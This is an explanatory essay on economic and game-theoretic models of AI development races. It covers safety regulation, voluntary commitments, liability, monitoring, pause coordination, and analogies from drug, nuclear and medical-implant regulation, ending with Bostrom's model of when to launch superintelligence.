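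With the correction, the conditional strategy spreads only when safety is also better for the group. Any excess caution among developers therefore comes from the always-safe strategy, which requires a chance of detection above roughly 18% per step. The case for encouraging risk-taking still holds where monitoring is good and the danger is small, as in the worked example, but not where monitoring is poor.

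Detection matters much less in a short race, where losing one step's income is trivial compared with the prize. Extending the punishment so that a detected developer also loses its income for many later steps has no effect in a short race, but in a long race it works as well as guaranteed detection. *To regulate or not* therefore recommends controlling the speed of development in short races and focusing mainly on monitoring in long ones.

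This is encouraging for light regulation on long timelines, because much of that regulation makes carelessness easier to notice. It would deter carelessness much less if one prize were worth far more than everything a company could earn before winning it.

### More developers, shared harm and unequal influence

Additional developers make short races more dangerous. The risk at which safety is better for the group stays at 1 − 1/s, but the risk at which imitation favours safety rises to

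1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where N is the number of developers in the race and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. With five developers and a speed of 1.5, this threshold is 94%, up from 78% with two. A single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. A safety rule would therefore help at any risk from 33% to 94%.

In long races, adding developers makes safety look worse for the group because the model holds total income fixed while every developer pays the full cost of precautions. With an income of 4 and a cost of 1, five safe developers would each earn 0.8 per step, pay 1, and lose 0.2. A real market might well shrink to fewer companies before that happened, so this result is weak evidence about whether a crowded industry can afford to be careful.

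*To regulate or not* also considers setbacks that hurt a safe rival as well as the developer responsible. In a short race this changes nothing, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the prize anyway. In a long race it makes caution less rewarding. At a 25% chance of detection, the risk above which imitation favours the always-safe strategy rises from 40% to 60% if the safe rival loses everything too. The paper considers this an improvement because fewer developers are then safer than their joint profits require.

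However, the paper's calculation leaves out much of the shared harm, because one unsafe developer's setback does not hurt another unsafe developer. If either of two unsafe developers could independently ruin both, each would keep its earnings with probability (1 − p_r)². The risk above which safety is better for the group would then fall from 33% to about 18%, both in the short race and in the long race with 50% detection.

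In the models so far, every developer has been equally likely to meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks, where each competes with and copies its neighbours. Arranging them on a grid, with four neighbours each, made almost no difference. Networks in which a few developers have very many connections did much better. In short races they reduced unsafe behaviour over a wide range of risks, though not enough to make regulation unnecessary. In long races they increased risk-taking, mostly where this benefited the group.

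Well-connected developers have this influence because they take part in more races, so their payoffs add up and others imitate them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, the benefit almost vanished. They also tested the effect of making some developers always act safely. In short races, converting the best-connected developers this way reduced unsafe behaviour sharply when safety was better for the group, and much more gradually when it was not. In a long race, converting just the best-connected developer out of 1,000 was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the group would have earned more by taking risks.

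This seems to favour rules for the most influential companies, while in the Armstrong model a strict rule for the leader alone could let a more dangerous rival win. A well-connected developer in the network can lose one race and still set an example in many others. If only one race matters, other developers have no chance to follow the example of a careful developer that loses it.

### Sanctions and pledges

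Punishing unsafe developers in a short race can go too far. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares a race without penalties to one in which every unsafe developer faces a sanction that slows it down. The sanction reduces unsafe behaviour where safety is better for the group, but also where it isn't. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the setback risk and the gain in speed in advance. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) notes that the data for such estimates usually don't exist early in development.

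Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to commit to safety. Before a short race, each may offer to sign a safety agreement, which takes effect only if the rival signs too. A developer that signs and then skips precautions faces a sanction from the rival or an outside institution, while one that refuses to sign may take risks without punishment.

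The scheme works because signatories stop taking precautions when their rival refuses to sign. In the earlier short-race example, ignoring the small cost of signing, two signatories earn 50 each per step at a 60% setback risk. A developer that refuses earns 30 against anyone, because it no longer meets a safe rival it can easily beat, so signing spreads. At a 10% risk, two signatories still earn 50 each, but developers that refuse earn 67.5, so refusing spreads. In both cases, developers end up doing what is best for them as a group, and the regulator never has to estimate the risk.

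Cheats can undermine the scheme by signing and then breaking their promise. In one case that Han and colleagues studied, the sanction cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a safe developer, and slowed the developer imposing it by 0.3. Cheating gave no advantage in that case, but some cheats survived when the sanction slowed the developer imposing it by as much as it slowed the cheat.

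This arrangement is stronger than the industry's usual promises. The model requires binding commitments, but companies can drop those promises when they become inconvenient, as leading developers had done by July 2026 with their commitments to pause. Safe developers also enforce the agreement by threatening to become unsafe themselves, which is alarming when carelessness could cause a catastrophe. The results cover only two developers at a time in short races. With ten companies in one race, a single refusal might release the other nine from their promises, unless the agreement said otherwise.

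### How far the conclusions hold

In all these papers, welfare means the average payoff of developers, so it leaves out customers who gain from better products and bystanders who suffer from accidents. If a setback harms the public h times as much as it harms the developer, the risk above which safety is better falls from 1/3 to 1/(3(1 + h)) in the worked examples. When the public loses nine times as much as the developer, for example, a risk of 3.3% is enough to justify precautions. Counting customers could raise the threshold again if skipping precautions brought them useful products sooner. But for dangers such as engineered pathogens, h would be so large that the threshold would be close to zero.

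The short-race threshold also depends on counting payoffs per step. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones, only sooner, but their payoff in the model is 1.5 times as large, as if another race for an equal prize began at once. That may suit a series of products, but not a prize that can be won only once, such as control of the first transformative AI. If arriving sooner had no value in itself, safety would be better for the group at any setback risk above zero, while imitation would still favour carelessness up to a risk of 67%. A safety rule would then help at every risk in between. Transformative AI probably falls somewhere between these two cases, because curing diseases a few years earlier would be very valuable.

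A similar problem affects the claim that a long race needs more risk-taking. The model applies the same total setback risk to a race of 100 steps and a race of a million. If each unsafe step instead carried a 0.01% chance of a setback, an unsafe developer would face a total risk of about 0.7% in a 100-step race, 49% in a 10,000-step race and nearly 100% in a million-step race. To keep the total below 33% in a million-step race, the chance per step would have to be less than about one in 1.6 million. So if a race were long enough to make developers careful, their caution would usually be worthwhile. The model also exaggerates in the other direction by assuming that a setback wipes out all past income, whereas a company that fails after twenty years has still paid its staff and shareholders for most of that time.

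*To regulate or not* says that a regulator needs to know whether a race is short or long, though not exactly how long. Even that distinction is hard to judge, because it depends on the value of a prize that nobody has won. But in the example with 50% detection, a safety rule never lowers developers' payoffs when the setback risk is above 33%. It raises them if the race is short and is unnecessary if the race is long. A regulator who is confident that the risk is that high does not need to settle the argument about timelines before adopting the rule.

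Imitation is a weaker basis for predictions about frontier AI. It requires many developers and repeated races, so that companies can see which strategies succeed. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they may get no second attempt at transformative AI. But they release products repeatedly, and could learn from those releases whether customers punish carelessness.

In the model, safety rules can suppress innovation in a long race mainly because precautions are expensive, costing each developer half its income (1 of the 2 it earns at each step). Without detection, safety is better for the group in a long race when the setback risk exceeds 2c/b, the share of income that precautions consume. The speed gained by skipping precautions doesn't affect this threshold, because total income is the same however fast developers go. The "innovation" that safety rules suppress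 in a long race is therefore only the money that developers would have saved on precautions.

The conclusion changes if precautions cost less. If they took 5% of a developer's income, they would be worthwhile whenever the risk of a setback was above 5%. Light regulation costs even less, but it also prevents less than the precautions in the model, which remove the risk entirely. A reporting duty that took 1% of income would pay for itself in developers' profits alone if it cut the chance of a setback by about one percentage point.

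## How an uncertain finish affects developers' caution

The race game in the previous section has a fixed number of steps, but no AI developer knows how far away transformative AI is. This uncertainty can make developers more careful, because a company that drops its precautions cannot count on winning before its rivals find out.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Two equally able companies are taking every precaution, and the first to finish wins a prize of B, so each has expected winnings of B/2. Either could take a decisive lead by dropping its precautions. Its rival would notice after a year and do the same, making their chances equal again, and neither would ever resume its precautions. A company that finishes without precautions has a probability p of suffering a setback and winning nothing.

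Let h be the chance that the race ends before the rival notices. A company that cheats can then expect

h(1 − p)B + (1 − h)(1 − p)B/2 = (1 + h)(1 − p)B/2.

Staying careful is better if this is less than B/2, which means

p > h/(1 + h).

The table applies this to forecasts in which the race has a constant chance of ending each year, and to a race that ends on a date everyone knows.

| When the race ends | Chance that it ends within a year | Companies can stay careful if the setback risk is above |
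|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, 30-year median | 2% | 2% |
| Uncertain, 12-year median | 6% | 5% |
| Uncertain, 3-year median | 21% | 17% |
| Uncertain, 1-year median | 50% | 33% |
| On a known date | 100% in the final year | 50% |

The 50% threshold applies no matter how distant the known date is. If the race were certain to end in exactly twelve years, the companies could stay careful for eleven of them, but in the final year neither would have to fear a response to cheating. When the finish is uncertain, a company that cheats always risks a response.

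Detecting recklessness sooner can support as much caution as a longer timeline. If the rival noticed it after three months instead of a year, a 3-year median would support as much caution as a 12-year median does in the table. This is a good reason to require reporting and inspections on any timeline. But the example shows only that caution can last once it starts. It may never start, because if each company expects the other to be reckless, both will be, whatever the forecast.

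### An experiment with a random ending

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 paper by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, shows how people behave in a race like this. Online participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A round paid at most 2.4 units, so this was a short race in the previous section's terms.

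A winner who had always been unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The next table shows players' expected earnings if they never changed their approach.

| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
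| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair of players did far better if both stayed safe. But one unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who was always safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, one unsafe round carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance: that players would play more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups played unsafely about 56% of the time, and their attitude to risk made no clear difference.

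The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members were unsafe 64% of the time, which was significantly more often in a simple comparison. But the groups took part at different times, and their makeup differed. For example, 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe behavior was not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age and other traits.

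An exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe move. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

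The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In the simpler regressions, if anything, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe.

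Every group faced the same random ending, so the study does not measure how uncertainty itself affects caution. That would require a comparison with races of a known length, or with a different chance of ending. The results suggest that people may fail to be careful even when caution would benefit both players. By the formula in the invented example, a 20% chance of ending should make lasting caution possible at any risk above 17%. The two games differ in some details, but participants who faced risks of 60% and 90% still acted unsafely more than half the time. They were anonymous strangers playing for a few pounds, whereas AI companies can negotiate and make public promises.

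In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models, in races with two to five players and the same random ending (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recall the rules well but be poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. The models' choices also changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or presented the response options differently, even though the rules stayed the same. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. The results apply only to the models and prompts tested, so they are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

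### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

A company has less reason to be careful if it expects a rival to go ahead regardless. David Tan, a finance researcher, takes this to its limit in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI system worth V, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy takes all its value. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. A player who deploys first can expect

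πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while a player who lets the other go first can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so each player wants to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 20. The players race to deploy once the system is worth 1.25. A developer with no rival would wait until it was worth 6.25, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until 11.25. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the lone developer's threshold would rise to about 51 and the planner's to about 101, but the competing players would still deploy at 1.25. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

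Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. If a player thinks its system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, deploying first seems to protect the world. With the same costs, that player would deploy a system even if it had no commercial value. It would be even more eager to deploy first if the possible catastrophe were worse.

Tan suggests two ways to make the catastrophe affect developers' decisions again. One is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys. A regulator would require the developer to deposit the money with an independent third party in advance, and the developer would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the liability has to be twice D for the racers' threshold to match the planner's, because the planner counts both players' losses. Nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe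 as collateral, but smaller sums still help. In the example, a liability of 10 would triple the racers' threshold to 3.75.

The other is to share the prize. If the loser receives a share S of the system's value, the racers' threshold becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π]. The loser would have to receive 44% for this to reach the planner's threshold. A 20% share would raise it only from 1.25 to about 2.1, so modest profit-sharing would close little of the gap in a race this dangerous.

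Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable disaster, would not slow the race. It might convince players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a catastrophe cancels out in the model. However, a warning shot might also show that AI systems are less likely to be safe, which does affect the model's result. If players lowered their estimate of π from 80% to 40%, their threshold would double to 2.5. That is still a weak response to such alarming news, so governments have a reason not to rely on an accident to restrain developers.

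The whole argument depends on the assumption that a player who holds back changes nothing. The other player deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so holding back does not even buy time for more safety research. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that the rival would hold back too, leaving both with nothing gained or lost. The threshold then becomes

V = [I + q(1 − π)D]/π.

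With q at 10%, the threshold in the example rises from 1.25 to 1.75, or to 6.25 if the catastrophe is ten times worse. So even a small chance that restraint will be mutual makes the size of the catastrophe matter again, and an agreement that is not fully reliable can still make developers more careful.

Some companies may also prefer not to go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead companies to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but can also lead them to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments. The incentive to wait disappears if the first failure would leave no one able to learn from it.

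### When a leader pauses

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful result in the September 2026 paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can change their speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced AI has moved beyond what safety research can handle. A leader that pauses therefore makes everyone safer until either its rival or safety research catches up.

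The companies care only about their profits, which a catastrophe would end. To see when they would slow down, suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Safety research advances at half the full speed of AI progress. Whenever AI is ahead of safety research, there is a constant yearly risk of catastrophe.

If both companies race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both slow down to the pace of safety research, profits grow by about 5%, without any risk. The model then gives three outcomes:

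- **Below a 5% yearly risk**, the companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because racing adds more to their profits than the risk takes away.
- **Between 5% and 10%**, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- **Above 10%**, always racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

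These thresholds are far too high for the public. At a yearly risk of 4%, two companies that raced for ten years would have about a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe, and slowing down would still not be in their commercial interest. Companies would slow down voluntarily only at levels of danger well above those at which most governments would want to step in.

Faster safety research lowers the thresholds. If it advanced at 90% of the speed of AI, they would fall to 1% and 2%, because companies would have to slow down only slightly to match it. Public funding for safety research could therefore make companies more willing to slow down, as well as making AI safer directly.

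The companies also have to slow down before safety research is too far behind. Suppose the yearly risk is 8% and they discount future profits by 15% a year. Two companies that are level will pause if safety research needs no more than about 2.3 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they will keep racing indefinitely, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and existing AI would remain dangerous throughout the pause. At a 20% yearly risk, they would accept a pause of about five years.

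Secrecy matters most when the companies are barely willing to cooperate. With the same numbers, a joint slowdown can hold at a 6% risk only if each company learns of the other's progress within about two years. At an 8% risk, the slowdown can hold even if that takes about eight years, and above 10%, it can hold however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan mainly because their models differ on what happens when one company holds back. In Tan's model, its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, which is most plausible when the two are level and close to the finish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that is behind poses no extra danger until it catches up, and it may then slow down too. The rewards also differ. Tan's players compete for one prize that the winner keeps, while Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and its companies keep earning profits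 during a pause and can start again later.

So each model may fit a different stage of the same race. Years before transformative AI, companies earn money from products and have time to respond to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. If they come to believe that a decisive breakthrough is months away, their situation will be more like the one Tan models. A government that wants companies to restrain themselves is more likely to succeed while the finish still seems distant.

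### Trust and the problem of stopping first

The previous model lets companies resume development after a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the harder case in which stopping is permanent. In this model, the uncertainty is about danger. A catastrophe strikes when AI crosses a certain level of capability, but nobody knows what that level is.

If each company can immediately see when the other stops, both stop in time to avoid the worst outcome. They stop no later than the point where another year of progress, with the rival stopped, would raise a company's profits by a smaller percentage than the yearly risk of catastrophe. At that point, a company racing alone would choose to stop, so its rival can stop first, confident that it will follow.

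That reasoning fails if news travels slowly. A company that stops may be left behind for a long time before its rival finds out, so both may keep going until a catastrophe is certain. Faster news prevents this, but it also tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

Companies may also suspect that a rival will never stop. If they have little trust in each other, they race until a catastrophe happens, even though each would rather stop if the other did. If they have moderate trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. Better monitoring can then do harm at first, because it makes waiting for the other company to stop more attractive. Stopping immediately makes sense again only when monitoring becomes fast enough.

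The heads of AI companies have described much the same problem. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied "I think so," according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

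A law could solve the problem of who stops first by requiring everyone to stop on the same date, which disclosure alone could not do. But the law would have to cover every company capable of continuing, and inspectors would need to be able to check that all of them had complied.

### More companies and common rules

All these models have two developers, or mostly two, but the real race has more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that companies expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) as long as the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies expect building AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway.

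Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's public policy school that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This is the same logic as in Tan's model, but here it depends on how many companies are racing.

The number of companies also changes the effect of limits on computing power and other resources. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a race with few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety. When the number of companies exceeds the critical number, more resources increase the danger. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race but increase it in a race between two or three companies. The cap would still delay AGI, which might have other benefits, such as giving a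 legislature time to act.

The research also helps explain why AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on development. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Common rules achieve the same result without requiring any company to trust a competitor's promise. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a co-author, says companies' calls for industry-wide rules therefore need not be acts of public-minded restraint.

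Companies that ask for regulation may not be trying to reduce danger, since established companies can use rules to keep out competitors. It helps to check whether a proposed rule would slow down the companies asking for it. A limit on how fast the leading companies can develop AI would fit a wish to slow the race, while a licence that only large companies could afford would fit a wish to keep out competitors. Some rules would do both, and if having fewer companies makes the race safer, a regulator might have to accept less competition in return.

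### What to settle while the finish is far off

Some arrangements are much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a prize. If they promise to give the loser 44% of it, each can still expect half the prize on average. Once one company has a 90% chance of winning, the same promise would cut its expected share from 90% to about 55%. That company would probably refuse unless it was very worried about a catastrophe.

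Worry about a dangerous race might sometimes be enough to make the likely winner agree to share its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 model of companies that agree in advance to share extraordinary profits, finds that companies gain most from such a deal when the competition is most dangerous. Even a deal made well into the race can leave companies and society better off if everyone knows how capable each company is. A late agreement is therefore worth seeking, but a government that waits for one is relying on the likely winner to be worried enough to sign.

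Tan also thinks monitoring is more useful early. While inspections show that a rival is years from deployment, the leader has time to weigh the risks properly. Near the finish, a company that learns from the same inspections that it is about to lose could rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore pair monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the loser has less to fear.

Heavy liability needs preparation too. A developer cannot forfeit money for lacking a safety certificate until someone can issue one, which requires trained inspectors and tests that reliably separate safe systems from dangerous ones. Governments can start building that capacity without deciding when transformative AI will arrive or slowing any company down in the meantime.

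## What heavy regulation costs and buys over a long project

Heavy regulation that delays a short project by a few months may delay a long one by several years. But a long project also leaves more time for accidents. Whether a long timeline weakens the case for strict rules depends on whether the delay or the risk of accidents grows faster with the length of the project.

Several drawbacks of heavy regulation grow with a project's length. Developers pay for audits and paperwork every year, and if each stage takes longer, everyone waits longer for the benefits. Investors facing a longer wait may abandon a project or never fund it, and small companies are usually the first to run out of money. Developers also have more time to move their work to a country with looser rules. By contrast, a licence fee or a final review costs about the same however long the project takes.

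The benefits of heavy regulation can also grow with the length of a project. Rules that make daily work safer prevent more accidents the longer the work goes on, and they help developers catch errors before years of later work depend on them. Any delay the rules cause also gives safety researchers more time. But some dangers arise only when a system is finished, and these are no larger if the system takes fifteen years to build instead of three.

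### How the sums change with length

Suppose strict rules make a project take 20% longer, and people discount its benefits by 5% for each year of waiting. Each year of work carries a 1% risk of a serious accident, and the rules halve that risk. The long-race model included only developers' payoffs, but this example includes the project's value to everyone.

| | 3-year project | 15-year project |
|---|---|---|
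| Delay | 7 months | 3 years |
| Value lost through delay | 3% | 14% |
| Accident risk without the rules | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| Accident risk with the rules | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| Reduction in risk | 1.2 points | 5.3 points |

With a longer project, the cost and benefit of heavy regulation both grow four to five times. At either length, the rules are worth having if an accident would cost more than about two and a half times what the project is worth. So when danger builds up year by year, a long timeline makes little difference to the case for strict rules.

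The result changes if the only danger is a single 10% risk of an accident when the project is finished. Halving that risk lowers it by 5 percentage points whether the project took three years or fifteen, but the delay still reduces the short project's value by 3% and the long one's by 14%. The rules are therefore justified only if an accident would do harm equal to at least 0.6 times the value of the short project, or 2.8 times the value of the long one.

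A government could avoid most of that cost by applying its strictest rules only in the last three years of the fifteen-year project. The rules would then cost 3% of the project's value and still save the full 5 points. But the government would have to know when those three years had begun. If a disaster would cost ten times the project's value, waiting is better only if the government has at least a 77% chance of recognizing this in time. If a disaster would cost a hundred times the project's value, it needs a 98% chance.

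It is hard to be that confident about AI when well-informed forecasters disagree by years. Three years' warning would also be too little for a law that takes five years to enforce, unless the legislature had already passed it and set it to tighten in stages.

With a discount rate of 1% a year instead of 5%, the delay would reduce the long project's value by only 3%. Someone who cares nearly as much about people in 2045 as about people today should therefore worry less about a delay of a few years, provided that the benefits eventually arrive.

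### Drugs and reactors

Regulators require drug companies to complete years of trials before selling a drug, and the patent keeps running during the trials. If a patent lasts 20 years and trials take 5, the company has 15 years of protected sales. Stretching the trials by a fifth would take away one of those years, or 7%. If the trials take 15 years, the same stretch would reduce protected sales from five years to two, a loss of 60%. Some countries extend patents to make up for part of the delay.

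The evidence that long trials discourage research is mixed. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* cites a finding that private companies invest less in conditions that patients survive for longer. Trials that measure survival take longer for these conditions, which delays sales. But the paper's own data seem to contradict that finding. Companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and three of these have five-year survival rates of 72% to 99% even at stage III. These cancers are very common, however, so the size of the market may have outweighed the delay.

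A large enough reward can attract companies to slow projects. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, a study of cancer drugs, notes that these drugs accounted for 4,006 randomised trials in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials. It suggests that high returns more than made up for the cost and the risk of failure. Companies that expect transformative AI to be worth trillions of dollars are therefore unlikely to give up because a licence takes an extra year, but a small developer with a modestly profitable medical tool might well.

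Regulators can also become faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. After a 1992 law and later reforms gave it more resources and fixed timetables, the median fell to about 9.9 months. At a 5% discount rate, the shorter wait reduces a drug's value by about 4% instead of 10%. But these figures cover only the review, which comes after years of trials.

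Nuclear power stations face a different cost of delay. A reactor earns nothing until it is finished, so its builder pays interest on everything spent so far. As an illustration, if the builder spends money evenly and borrows at 7%, interest adds about 20% to the cost of a five-year project and 45% to that of a ten-year one. Stretching the work by a fifth would raise the total cost of the five-year project by 4% and that of the ten-year one by 8%. Real reactors also run late because of design changes and inexperienced builders, so safety rules don't account for the whole overrun.

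AI developers are less exposed to this problem because they can sell today's models while they build the next ones. Their data centres are more like reactors, because a rule that left expensive chips idle for even a few months would cost a great deal.

### What happened to medical implants

Medical implants show how legal risk can hold back a whole field. In the late 1980s, patients began to have serious problems with jaw implants. Vitek, the leading producer of these implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. These companies sold materials to many industries and had little to gain from staying in one with so much legal risk, so a growing number stopped supplying implant makers.

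Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not distort the result. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Implant patenting also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes a loss of interest among patients a less likely explanation.

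In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, more than a decade after the trouble began. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the value of injuries avoided because fewer faulty devices reached the market.

Lawsuits did less lasting damage when they targeted the companies that had made the faulty product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new product in the same category. The effect did not spread to other categories, and applications recovered soon after the case ended. The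 companies' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

The nearest equivalent of DuPont in AI is a company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of start-ups. The 2019 study names AI as a field where the same problem could arise, because harms are hard to predict and a start-up may go bankrupt instead of paying for them. A law that made the model's developer pay for every customer's mistake might lead the developer to refuse customers in medicine. The law would do less damage if it held each company responsible for what that company could control.

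But the comparison is limited because a faulty implant harms the patient who has it, while a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never used it. Keeping some AI products off the market could therefore be worth much more than $4.1 billion a year. Patents are also a poor guide to AI progress because developers often keep their best methods secret.

Approval before release can sometimes make a company's legal position more predictable. In 2008 the US Supreme Court confirmed that federal law took precedence over state liability law for medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices then became less common. An AI licence could offer similar protection to developers whose systems pass safety tests. However, this would be a bad bargain if the tests missed the most serious risks and developers no longer had to pay for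 the resulting harm.

### The cost of delay in lives

The strongest case against delay is based on lives rather than profits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, asks when people alive today should want someone to launch a superintelligence.

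His simplest calculation compares launching at once with never launching. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

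Governments can also wait while safety research continues, so Bostrom then asks how long they should wait. Let p be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone and r the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the much lower chance after a successful one. Bostrom's formula implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

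rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. On the right, m₀(1 − p) is the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have saved them. The small m₁ accounts for the year of ordinary life people live while they wait. The next table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
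|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Very slow research makes waiting nearly useless, and a long wait is unnecessary when research is fast enough to finish the work soon. In the model, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, which is still very high.

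These waiting times are probably too short, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's aims. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but implies about 200 million deaths a year. The true number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. If the death rate is lowered to match, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months when the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the wait is still years instead of months.

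Bostrom's more detailed model supports saving strict rules for the end. In it, safety research progresses fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. If AGI is ten years away and research reduces an initial risk of 50% by 5% a year until it arrives, then the best pause after its arrival is 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then releasing it carefully.

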